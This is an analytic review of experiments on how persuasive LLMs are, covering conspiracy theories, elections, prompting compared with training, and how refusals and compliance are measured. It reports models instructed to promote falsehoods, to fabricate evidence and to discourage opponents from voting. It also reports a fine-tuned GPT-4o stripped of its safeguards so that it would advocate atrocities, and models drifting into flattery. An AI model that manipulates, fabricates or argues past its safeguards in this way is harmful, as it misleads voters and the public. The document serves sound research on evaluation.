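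GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was instructed to argue in favor, and declined outright in another 15.6%. The intention-to-treat effect of the instruction to promote conspiracy theories was therefore to reduce belief in them. A propagandist using this prompt and model would have got the same result, but we can infer little from it about how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be with a prompt it followed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had complied with the same kind of prompt 97% of the time. The company evidently changed something between the two models, but an experiment that varies only the prompt can't show what.

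### Corrections and social media posts

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the falsehoods before anyone left. People who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the 814-person experiment, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. In the experiment with newer models, Costello and colleagues gave the correction to both the promotion and debunking groups. It reversed the effect of promotion but preserved the effect of debunking, so people were not just rejecting whatever they had last heard.

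The correction came within minutes and combined a rebuttal with an admission of deceit. Someone misled by a chatbot in ordinary life is unlikely to get either so soon. The result shows that the new beliefs were fragile when challenged immediately, but not how long they would last unchallenged.

Participants in the last experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by 4.1 with Gemini, but fell by 20.8 with GPT-5.2.

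Costello and colleagues estimate that, when the model complied, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. Their figure for all conversations is 28 times, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate it. They suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Debunking had the larger effect on posts even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the model's side, which supports this explanation. However, no one actually posted anything. Earlier research has found that stated intentions to share predict real sharing fairly well, but people might be embarrassed to tell a researcher they would post a conspiracy theory.

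### Opposite candidates in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reported experiments on the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, in which a model argued for one of two opposing candidates. In the American experiment, about two months before the vote, 2,306 participants each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They discussed either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to the participant.

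Preferences shifted toward the model's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), this is more than political advertising achieves on average, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the model's candidate, and when the model discussed policy rather than personality.

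A shift of 2 points may not change anyone's vote. One referee raised this concern in the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on the study and the authors' replies. The researchers had also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the difference between the two groups in the percentage who would vote for each candidate:

| Election | Candidate | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
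|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each of these differences combines a shift toward the candidate in one group with a shift away in the other, so it overstates what one campaign's chatbot could achieve. The change within a single group is smaller. In Canada, the prompt favoring Mark Carney raised his support by 5.0 points, and the prompt favoring Pierre Poilievre raised his by 7.2. In the United States, the gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Neither the left-leaning nor the right-leaning side was consistently more persuasive.

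The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on how people felt about the measure beforehand. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. That explanation would also fit the larger shifts on a ballot measure that few people had thought about.

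The American prompts were not exact mirrors, which complicates the comparison between countries. Besides promoting its candidate, the model had to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. A Trump supporter in the Harris group therefore talked to a model instructed both to win them over and to discourage them from voting. Vargiu and Nai, two of the study's referees, pointed out this conflict, and Lin and colleagues accepted that it might have weakened the American results. The attempt to discourage people had no significant effect on how likely they said they were to vote. The researchers dropped that instruction in Canada, where the effect on preferences was nearly three times as large, but the country and the candidates also differed.

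Claims in favor of Trump were less accurate than claims in favor of Harris, even though the prompts told the models to be fact-based. Claims for right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in Canada and Poland. According to the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues then examined the opening replies of 12 models and found the same gap between Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai think persuasion of this kind may exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

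The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as inaccurate. In one conversation, the model cited economic growth under Trump as proof of competence. The fact-checking model marked this down because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. That criticism is fair, but the fault is selective emphasis rather than a false statement. The lower accuracy brought no visible advantage, since the model that argued for Trump was no more persuasive than the one that argued for Harris. This is only suggestive because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, but it agrees with the conspiracy experiments, where honest and dishonest arguments had equal effects.

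### Barring the model from using facts

Lin and colleagues tested whether the model's persuasiveness depended on its use of facts. In Canada and Poland, they gave some participants a model whose prompt barred it from using facts and evidence. The effect on candidate preference fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to the news service Science in Poland. The results for voting intentions were less uniform. The ban reduced the increase in support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no significant difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. These results don't contradict the main finding, because a question about which candidate to vote for can miss small changes of opinion, but they do make it less certain.

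Lin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence are a key part of how the models persuade. They see this as a challenge to the theory that political loyalty blinds people to unwelcome facts. Chen and colleagues object that banning a model from saying certain things may make it clumsier in general, and this objection also applies to Lin and colleagues' conclusion.

The wording of the ban partly supports this objection. The prompt forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and other appeals to reason, as well as specific facts about the candidates. A referee called it "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what a model could possibly write under it. Lin and colleagues replied with examples, reproduced in the *Peer Review File*. In one, the model compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener tending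 the economy. The model could still write fluently and stay on the subject under the ban, but the text is so vague that few people would expect it to change a vote.

According to ratings of the conversations, the ban almost eliminated facts and evidence, as intended, but it also sharply reduced attempts to answer likely objections and to make people think the question through. Storytelling and efforts to build rapport increased. Because the ban changed several things at once, the experiment supports a broader conclusion than the one Lin and colleagues draw, namely that a case made with evidence and reasoning persuades better than general praise and metaphor. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the evidence alone.

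Two other groups in Poland help to assess the objection. One talked to a model that was forbidden to tailor its arguments to the individual, and this ban did not significantly reduce persuasion. A prohibition therefore does not by itself ruin a model's performance. But this ban was much less restrictive than the ban on facts, because the model could still reason and cite evidence.

The other group talked to a model with only a plain prompt. Lin and colleagues added this group because Vargiu and Nai had asked whether it was surprising for a model to be polite and fact-based when its prompt told it to be. The model with the plain prompt argued in nearly the same style, with plenty of facts, and persuaded about as well as the one with the detailed prompt (a difference of −1.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 2.7). This answers Vargiu and Nai's question, since the models argue from facts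 without being told to. It also strengthens Chen and colleagues' objection, because a ban on facts forces a model out of its usual way of arguing.

The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments was easier to interpret because one side had little need of falsehoods, and that side's results barely changed. A ban on facts affects both sides, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. A better test would let the model reason freely in every condition and vary only the evidence available to it, for example by supplying a file of verified facts in some conversations but not others. Researchers can also ask the model to use more facts than it normally would. The answer could differ, since a speaker with no facts may be unconvincing even if going from ten facts to twenty makes no difference.

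## Telling the model how to persuade, compared with training it to

Hackenburg and colleagues tested an information prompt, which encouraged the model to use facts, against six other strategies from research on persuasion and the plain prompt. They also varied the model's size, its training and the details it had about the participant, so their results allow a rare comparison between instructing a model and changing it.

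### Eight prompts for the same task

Across the three studies, 42,357 individuals took part, some of them more than once, which brings the total to 76,977 participants. They talked with 19 models about 707 positions on British politics. Ten came from YouGov opinion polls, including whether Britain should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers drew the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from positions that GPT-4o drafted.

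All eight prompts opened with the same paragraph, which told the model to win the participant's support for the position, to make people who already agreed agree more strongly, and not to reveal this aim. The plain prompt added one sentence, "To achieve your goal, be as persuasive as you can." The other seven cast the model as a canvasser with a particular speciality and listed techniques to use. The table gives each strategy's effect relative to the plain prompt, averaged over the three studies, and the number of checkable claims per conversation in the third study.

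| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Difference from plain prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, specific studies and expert opinions, arranged as a logical case | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any combination of the other six strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Many different reasons, with rebuttals, as a professional advocate would argue | +1.26 | 12.8 |
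| Social norms | Evidence that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | No strategy | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Links between the position and the participant's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Questions and listening first, arguments afterwards | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Each difference has a standard error of about 0.23 points, so moral reframing and deep canvassing were clearly worse than no advice. Social norms and storytelling made no detectable difference. The seven strategies averaged only 0.4 points above the plain prompt, so a campaign that picked one without testing it would have gained little.

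The information prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.41 to 2.81 points in all four sets of conversations (the first study had two). In the first set, where most of the models were open, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt. Deep canvassing did worst in the third study, which used only commercial models, falling 3.47 points behind the plain prompt.

The strategy prompts were much longer than the plain one and gave the model a role, and either difference could have affected its performance. But the deep canvassing and information prompts had the same format, and their results differed by 3.8 points, so the content of the advice mattered a great deal.

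### How the researchers varied training, size and personal data

Two of the other comparisons involved persuasion training. In the first, reward-model selection, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the most promising of the persuading model's candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point average effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point average of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's candidate replies resemble each other more, which leaves less to choose from. All the candidates also came from a single prompt, and the reward model might do better if it could choose between, for example, a story and a set of statistics.

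The second method, fine-tuning the two Llama models on successful earlier conversations, added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69. The fine-tuned models received no strategy prompt, while the others used all eight, so training was not the only difference between them. But the eight prompts averaged only about half a point more than the plain prompt in that study, so the difference in prompts probably didn't hide a large gain from fine-tuning.

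To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that differences in chat training would not affect the comparison. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion, compared with 1.59 across all models. Commercial models alone showed no reliable trend (0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85), but their developers had trained them in different and undisclosed ways, and outsiders had estimated their sizes.

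In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 405B moved it by 8.7, a much larger difference than any prompt produced. Their conclusion that size matters less than prompting and training is true only of the next increase in size beyond today's largest models.

To test personalisation, the researchers used information about the participant in half of the conversations. In the first study, they added the person's starting opinion and written reasons to the prompt. In the later studies, they also used details such as age, education and party when training the models and selecting replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no version increased it by more than one point. Personalising through the prompt alone changed persuasion by 0.06, −0.06 and 0.62 points in three separate comparisons. A model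 without this information could still tailor its arguments to what the participant typed, so these figures measure only the value of knowing about someone in advance.

The 3.5-point gap between the two releases of GPT-4o was larger than the gain from any of these methods. Excluding conversations with reward-model selection reduces the gap to 3.15 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI's later training, but they did not control what OpenAI changed.

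### Why 27% and 51% are not comparable

The paper's abstract reports that training and prompting raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27% respectively". This appears to make training almost twice as powerful. The 27% is the information prompt's gain over the plain prompt, and the 51% matches the gain from reward-model selection with Llama 3.1 8B:

Prompting: (10.60 − 8.34) / 8.34 = 27%

Training: (8.97 − 5.93) / 5.93 = 51%

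The gains are much closer in points, at 2.26 and 3.04. The second percentage is so high partly because Llama 3.1 8B was a weak persuader to begin with. For GPT-4.5, which moved opinion by 10.5 points, a gain of 3.04 points would have been an increase of 29%.

The figures also cover different models. The 27% for the information prompt is an average over all the studies, while the 51% for training comes from the one model that gained most. Selection improved Llama 3.1 405B by 28% and the commercial models by about 6%. The information prompt was also the best of seven strategies, so both percentages are the most favourable results of their kind.

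The method behind the 51% is also only loosely "training". Reward-model selection filters what the persuading model writes without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, which does change them, improved persuasion by about 4%.

The third study allows a fairer comparison because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned both the prompt and the use of selection with the same four commercial models. The information prompt gained 2.81 points over the plain prompt, while selection gained 0.80. In the second study, where about 70% of the relevant conversations used Llama models, the information prompt gained 2.05 points, close to the 2.32 that selection gained with the Llama models alone. A paragraph of instructions therefore did about as much as selection for open models and over three times as much for commercial ones. It also took far less work, since selection required tens of thousands of earlier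 conversations and at least a dozen replies for every one sent.

This doesn't mean that prompting is generally stronger than training, because the researchers tried only two training methods, and companies with more data and computing power have others. The gap between the GPT-4o releases suggests that a developer's training can have a larger effect than a good prompt even when, as far as outsiders know, the developer wasn't trying to make the model persuasive.

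### Whether the number of facts explains the gain

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the successful methods worked by putting more information into the conversation. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts for a sample of 198 messages agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation across strategies was 0.77 (0.76 in their preprint), and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

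The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. The interval is wide because the study had only eight prompts, regardless of how many people talked to the models. The interval for the gain per claim is much narrower (0.23 to 0.38), but that calculation seems to count the same eight prompts, used in four sets of conversations, as 32 independent data points, so the interval is probably too narrow.

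A more serious problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. The information prompt also told the model to use material the person was unlikely to know, cite experts, explain abstract ideas with analogies and answer common misconceptions. Any of these could have made the conversation more persuasive, and all of them would tend to increase the number of claims.

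The social norms prompt is a useful test because it increased the number of claims without most of these other features. In the third study it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive than the plain prompt, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The prompt asked for local statistics and endorsements, so many of its claims were presumably about who supported a policy rather than whether it would work. If so, the kind of claim matters at least as much as the number.

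The number of claims also explains little of the gain from reward-model selection. With the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have been selecting replies that were more persuasive for other reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. But these conditions differ in the model as well as the prompt, and a more capable model may both know more facts and argue better. When the researchers replaced the number of claims with participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", the correlation with persuasion was higher, at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). But participants rated this statement after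 reporting their final opinion, and someone who has just changed their mind may well conclude that they learned something.

The evidence makes it likely that substantive information helps these models persuade, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that each extra fact makes them more persuasive by a fixed amount. In experiments with newer models, covered in a later section, the information prompt did not always help.

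### More claims and a smaller share of accurate ones

The information prompt made all four commercial models in the third study more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. Each cell in the table gives the average for the other seven prompts, followed by the figure for the information prompt.

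| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made the most claims of any model and got more than half of them wrong. Yet it was far less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 13 fewer claims, another sign that the number of claims alone doesn't determine persuasion. The prompt's gain was 3.2 points larger with GPT-4.5 than with the older GPT-4o (1.4 to 4.9). The paper also reports a significant difference for the newer GPT-4o, but the p-value in its supplementary results is 0.056, just above the usual threshold.

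The newer GPT-4o made more accurate claims per conversation, even though they were a smaller share of its claims. Rough multiplication gives an increase from about 7 accurate claims per conversation to about 17, and from about 2 false or misleading claims to about 10.

The extra falsehoods may not have made the model more persuasive. In the second study, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. This is a weak test because the model barely became less accurate. Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. These results are consistent with the conspiracy experiments,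 in which GPT-4o was as effective at debunking theories with mostly true claims as it was at promoting them with many false ones.

If falsehoods don't persuade better, something else must explain why accuracy fell. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that carried out the study with several universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that keeps supplying facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, claims late in a conversation should be less accurate than early ones. Accuracy may also have fallen because the information prompt asks for specific studies and data points, which are easier to get wrong than general statements. In that case, even the first claims should be less accurate.

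More persuasion did not always come with less accuracy. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion almost unchanged. Reward-model selection lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 points while adding 2.32 points of persuasion, a much smaller loss of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained than with the information prompt on the newer GPT-4o. The accuracy scores are reasonably trustworthy, since the automated ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. But all the messages in that check came from the older GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models in the table, so errors in the ratings of Grok-3 or GPT-4.5 could have gone unnoticed.

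### One message or a conversation

Argyle and colleagues also used prompts to compare ways of persuading, but chose their strategies to test two theories. One is that an argument works better when it suits the listener's characteristics and beliefs. According to the other, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who think hard about a good argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. Researchers had found both hard to test because tailoring a message or holding a conversation usually involves a human persuader, who differs from a printed message in many other ways.

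In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on teachers expressing their social and political views in schools (1,819 participants). They randomly assigned each person to one of two control conditions or one of four forms of persuasion:

- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's survey answers
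- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change

They predicted that persuasion would increase in that order. They expected the interview to do best because people often resist information that contradicts their views, and an interviewer avoids confronting them with it.

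All four forms moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message. People also became more willing to vote for candidates who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The effects on respect for political opponents were weaker and inconsistent, so bringing people's opinions closer together did not reliably make them more tolerant.

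Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation. In two of their studies, some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.94 points more. They report this as 41% more persuasive, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved it by 3.60 points more, a 52% advantage.

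The two results are easier to reconcile than Hackenburg and colleagues suggest when they say that theirs "contrasts sharply" with the earlier finding. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If their general message moved opinion by 3 points, a conversation that was 50% more persuasive would have added only 1.5 points, which they could easily have missed. A study of this size would also have missed the 0.43-point gain from tailoring that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Argyle and colleagues can therefore rule out large benefits from conversation and tailoring on these two issues, but not the modest ones found later.

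Conversation may also have been more persuasive mainly because it contained far more text than a 200-word message, rather than because it was interactive. The comparison varied length and interaction together, so a long essay might have done as well.

The advantage also seems to have been short-lived. One month later, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations was 3.17 points and that of its message was 3.00. The conversations had lost almost two thirds of their initial effect, while the message had lost half. The interval for the message is wide (1.5 to 4.5), so conversation may have kept a small advantage. Still, under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, deeper thought should produce more durable change, so if the conversations had made people think harder, their effect should have faded more slowly than the message's.

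### When a strategy fails

A prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. It may describe the strategy badly, the model may carry out the strategy badly, or people may respond differently when a chatbot uses it. The ranking of prompts, with information at the top and deep canvassing at the bottom, may therefore differ from a ranking of the theories.

Deep canvassing comes from field experiments in which human canvassers went door to door and reduced prejudice against transgender people. Hackenburg and colleagues' version told the model to begin with open-ended questions and to offer evidence only once it understood the person's view. The moral reframing prompt also told the model to begin by exploring the person's values, and these two prompts were the least persuasive. Chats averaged only seven turns, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had less time to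 argue. The opening paragraph of every prompt also told the model to say hello "and then start persuading", which conflicts with an instruction to listen first. The two prompts may therefore have done poorly more because they delayed the argument in a short chat than because listening is unpersuasive.

Storytelling had a different problem. Its prompt described the model's strength as sharing "authentic personal experiences", which a language model does not have. The prompt also instructed the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent one. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so they had little reason to be moved by its story. A person telling a true story might do much better.

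Hackenburg and colleagues accept this point. They write that their results concern these strategies as the models carried them out, and that people may see an AI as less empathic than a person. The same caution applies to the successful information prompt. It may have come first because it relied on what the models do best. They can produce relevant facts on hundreds of topics within seconds, which few canvassers could do. Human persuaders given the same eight sets of instructions might finish in a different order.

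Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from conversation. Similarly, this result counts against the Elaboration Likelihood Model only if six turns with GPT-4 made people think harder than one message did. Six turns may also be too few for a motivational interview, since the person has to come up with their own reasons for changing their mind.

A campaign choosing a prompt only needs to know what works with the models it has, but a researcher who wants to know why people change their minds also needs evidence that the model did what the theory requires. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy, and the strategy assigned by the prompt always had the highest average score. They caution against relying heavily on these scores because no human checked them. The scores also measure only whether a strategy was present, not how well the model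 used it, so a transcript full of open-ended questions would score highly for deep canvassing even if the participant found them tiresome. The survey asked participants whether they felt understood, and comparing their answers between prompts would help show whether deep canvassing failed despite making people feel heard or because it didn't make them feel heard.

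## Whether the model does what the prompt says

A system prompt assigns a task, but a researcher has to read the transcripts to find out whether the model carried it out. A model told to argue for a policy may refuse, present both sides, hedge until little of the case remains, or start as instructed and then drift into agreeing with the participant. How to interpret any result depends on this compliance. A prompt can have a small effect because the model argued badly or because it hardly argued at all.

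### Measuring compliance from transcripts

The measured rate of compliance depends on how a study defines it. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation as compliant if the chatbot agreed to carry out the task. In their first study, every conversation on ordinary policy issues met that standard. A stricter rule would require the chatbot to keep arguing for the assigned side until the conversation ended.

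Direct refusals are easy to find. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) looked for the provider's own refusal signal, stock phrases at the start of a reply, and a plain "no" in the first turn (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). Indirect refusals are harder to detect because the model writes a fluent reply on the right subject but argues for the wrong side, as GPT-5.2 often did in the conspiracy experiments. These replies have to be read for their meaning, and with thousands of conversations, researchers usually give this job to another model, called a judge, and check a sample of its labels against human ones.

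Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge's quality. If two coders each labelled 90% of conversations as compliant at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, coders who agreed on 90% of conversations would have a kappa of only 0.44.

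Model judges usually agree with people about refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two people agreed completely on which of 100 replies complied with a request. A model judge labeled whether the refusal was explicit in each of the 77 that did not comply, and it matched the human labels on all but one (κ = 0.88). In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked a judge's refusal labels in several Indian languages. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in most, but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements. A judge that is reliable on average can therefore fail badly on particular questions, which matters because a persuasion experiment may use only one or two.

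Deciding whether a reply tries to persuade is harder. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had three researchers label a sample of messages, excluding refusals because they were too easy to label. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority on 84% of messages (κ = 0.66). The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.57 on a similar measure for several coders, so much of the difficulty lies in the concept rather than the judge. Kowal and colleagues also told models to persuade at a randomly chosen strength and asked the judge to identify that strength. On a 100-level scale, the judge was right at most 2% of the time and chose some values, such as 85, far too often. Ratings of how hard a model tried to persuade are therefore much less trustworthy than yes-or-no judgments of whether it tried.

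Kowal and colleagues found that models tried to persuade less often over ten turns as conversations drifted off topic or the model began flattering the listener. A compliance rate based on first replies can therefore overstate how much a model tries to persuade in a long conversation.

### From the effect of assignment to the effect of persuasion

A simple comparison of prompts estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which includes conversations where the model ignored its instructions. The complier effect is the effect among participants who received the persuasion because they were assigned to it. Researchers can estimate it from the intention-to-treat effect if they know how often the model tried to persuade under each prompt.

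Let d1 be the share of conversations containing the persuasion under the persuasive prompt, and d0 the share under the comparison prompt. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) divides participants into four types, whose names come from trials in which patients decide whether to take a treatment. In these experiments, the model mostly determines whether a conversation contains the persuasion, although the participant's messages can influence this.

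- Compliers get the persuasion only under the persuasive prompt.
- Always-takers get it under both prompts.
- Never-takers get it under neither.
- Defiers get it only under the comparison prompt.

Suppose there are no defiers. Everyone who gets the persuasion under the comparison prompt is then an always-taker, so always-takers make up d0 of the sample. Under the persuasive prompt, both always-takers and compliers get it, so compliers make up d1 − d0. If the prompt affects opinion only by delivering the persuasion, it makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers. The overall effect then comes entirely from the compliers:

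Intention-to-treat effect = (d1 − d0) × complier effect

Complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (d1 − d0)

*Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) lists five assumptions behind this formula. Two of them, random assignment and no interference between participants, are also needed for the simple comparison of prompts. The persuasive prompt must change how often persuasion occurs, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. Monotonicity rules out defiers. The exclusion restriction requires that the prompt affect opinion only through the persuasion it produces.

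Suppose final opinion averages 56 under a persuasive prompt and 53 under a neutral one, and a judge finds persuasion in 70% of conversations under the persuasive prompt and 10% under the neutral one. The intention-to-treat effect is 56 − 53 = 3 points, compliers are 70% − 10% = 60% of the sample, and the complier effect is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points.

The exclusion restriction is the doubtful assumption in persuasion experiments, because a refusal can also change opinions. In the example, 30% of participants are never-takers. Suppose the model responded to the persuasive prompt by giving them reasons the assigned position was wrong, and this left their opinions 2 points lower than a neutral chat would have. The overall effect of 3 points would then equal 0.6 times the complier effect, minus 0.3 × 2. The formula would understate the true complier effect, which would be 6 points. Something similar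 happened with GPT-5.2, which lowered belief in conspiracy theories on average when prompted to promote them.

The error is larger when fewer people are compliers. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) reports a simulation in which 85% of people were noncompliers and assignment alone shifted their outcomes by 0.20 standard deviations. The formula treats this entire shift as an effect on the remaining 15%. By simple arithmetic, that adds 0.85 × 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.1 standard deviations, to the estimate.

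The judge's mistakes also bias the result. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) examines this problem. If the judge in the example missed 10% of persuasive conversations and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the measured rates would be 66% and 18% instead of 70% and 10%. The difference would shrink from 60 points to 48, and the estimated complier effect would rise from 5 points to 6.25.

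Discarding the conversations in which the model refused leaves a non-random subset that no longer matches the comparison group. The formula avoids this problem by keeping every participant.

Someone deploying a model with a given prompt needs the intention-to-treat effect, because it includes the model's refusals. The complier effect is closer to the effect of persuasion when it occurs. The two differ more when fewer people receive the persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the people assigned to a covert persuader never had a conversation that mentioned the topic. The complier effect doesn't cover never-takers. If a model refuses only when told to promote the most harmful causes, the experiment can't show how persuasive it would be if it promoted them.

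### Unwilling models that look weak

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. All nine were automated, and GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in seven. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that changed nothing. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between model rankings was only 0.25, which suggests that the tests don't all measure a single ability. Leaving out direct refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation to 0.34.

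Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument and among the bottom two on all three stable manipulation tests. In one of the manipulation tests, the model had to trick its partner into saying a code word. Claude refused every game, so its score on that test doesn't measure how well it would have played.

Indirect refusals had a larger effect. One test asked models to write paragraphs supporting false factual claims. Models declined, either openly or by correcting the claim, between 12% of the time (EXAONE 4.0.1, from the South Korean company LG) and 84% of the time (Claude Fable 5.1). Those that declined more often scored lower (the rank correlation was −0.81). GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it supported the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median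 of 63% across the models. If its corrections never convinced the listener of the false claim, its overall success rate was about 33%. A model that always complied and succeeded at the median rate would look nearly twice as persuasive.

The 91% probably overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because it may have mainly supported the claims that were easiest to believe. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener and also classified which paragraphs supported the claim, so a paragraph that was clear to that model may have had an advantage in both roles. Still, the results show that a low score on a manipulation test can reflect stronger safeguards rather than weaker arguments.

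Whether a model refuses to persuade or is unable to matters for risk, because safeguards can fail while the ability remains. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards and tested it on promoting extreme acts such as torture and mass murder. Its refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of act, to 2% or less. A test that scored refusals as zero would have recorded this as a large gain in persuasiveness, even if the model argued no better than before.

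### Orders to manipulate and their effect on people

Propensity is how often a model uses a given kind of persuasion or manipulation under a given prompt. A model can use a tactic often even if it doesn't work, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured propensity and efficacy separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can assess.

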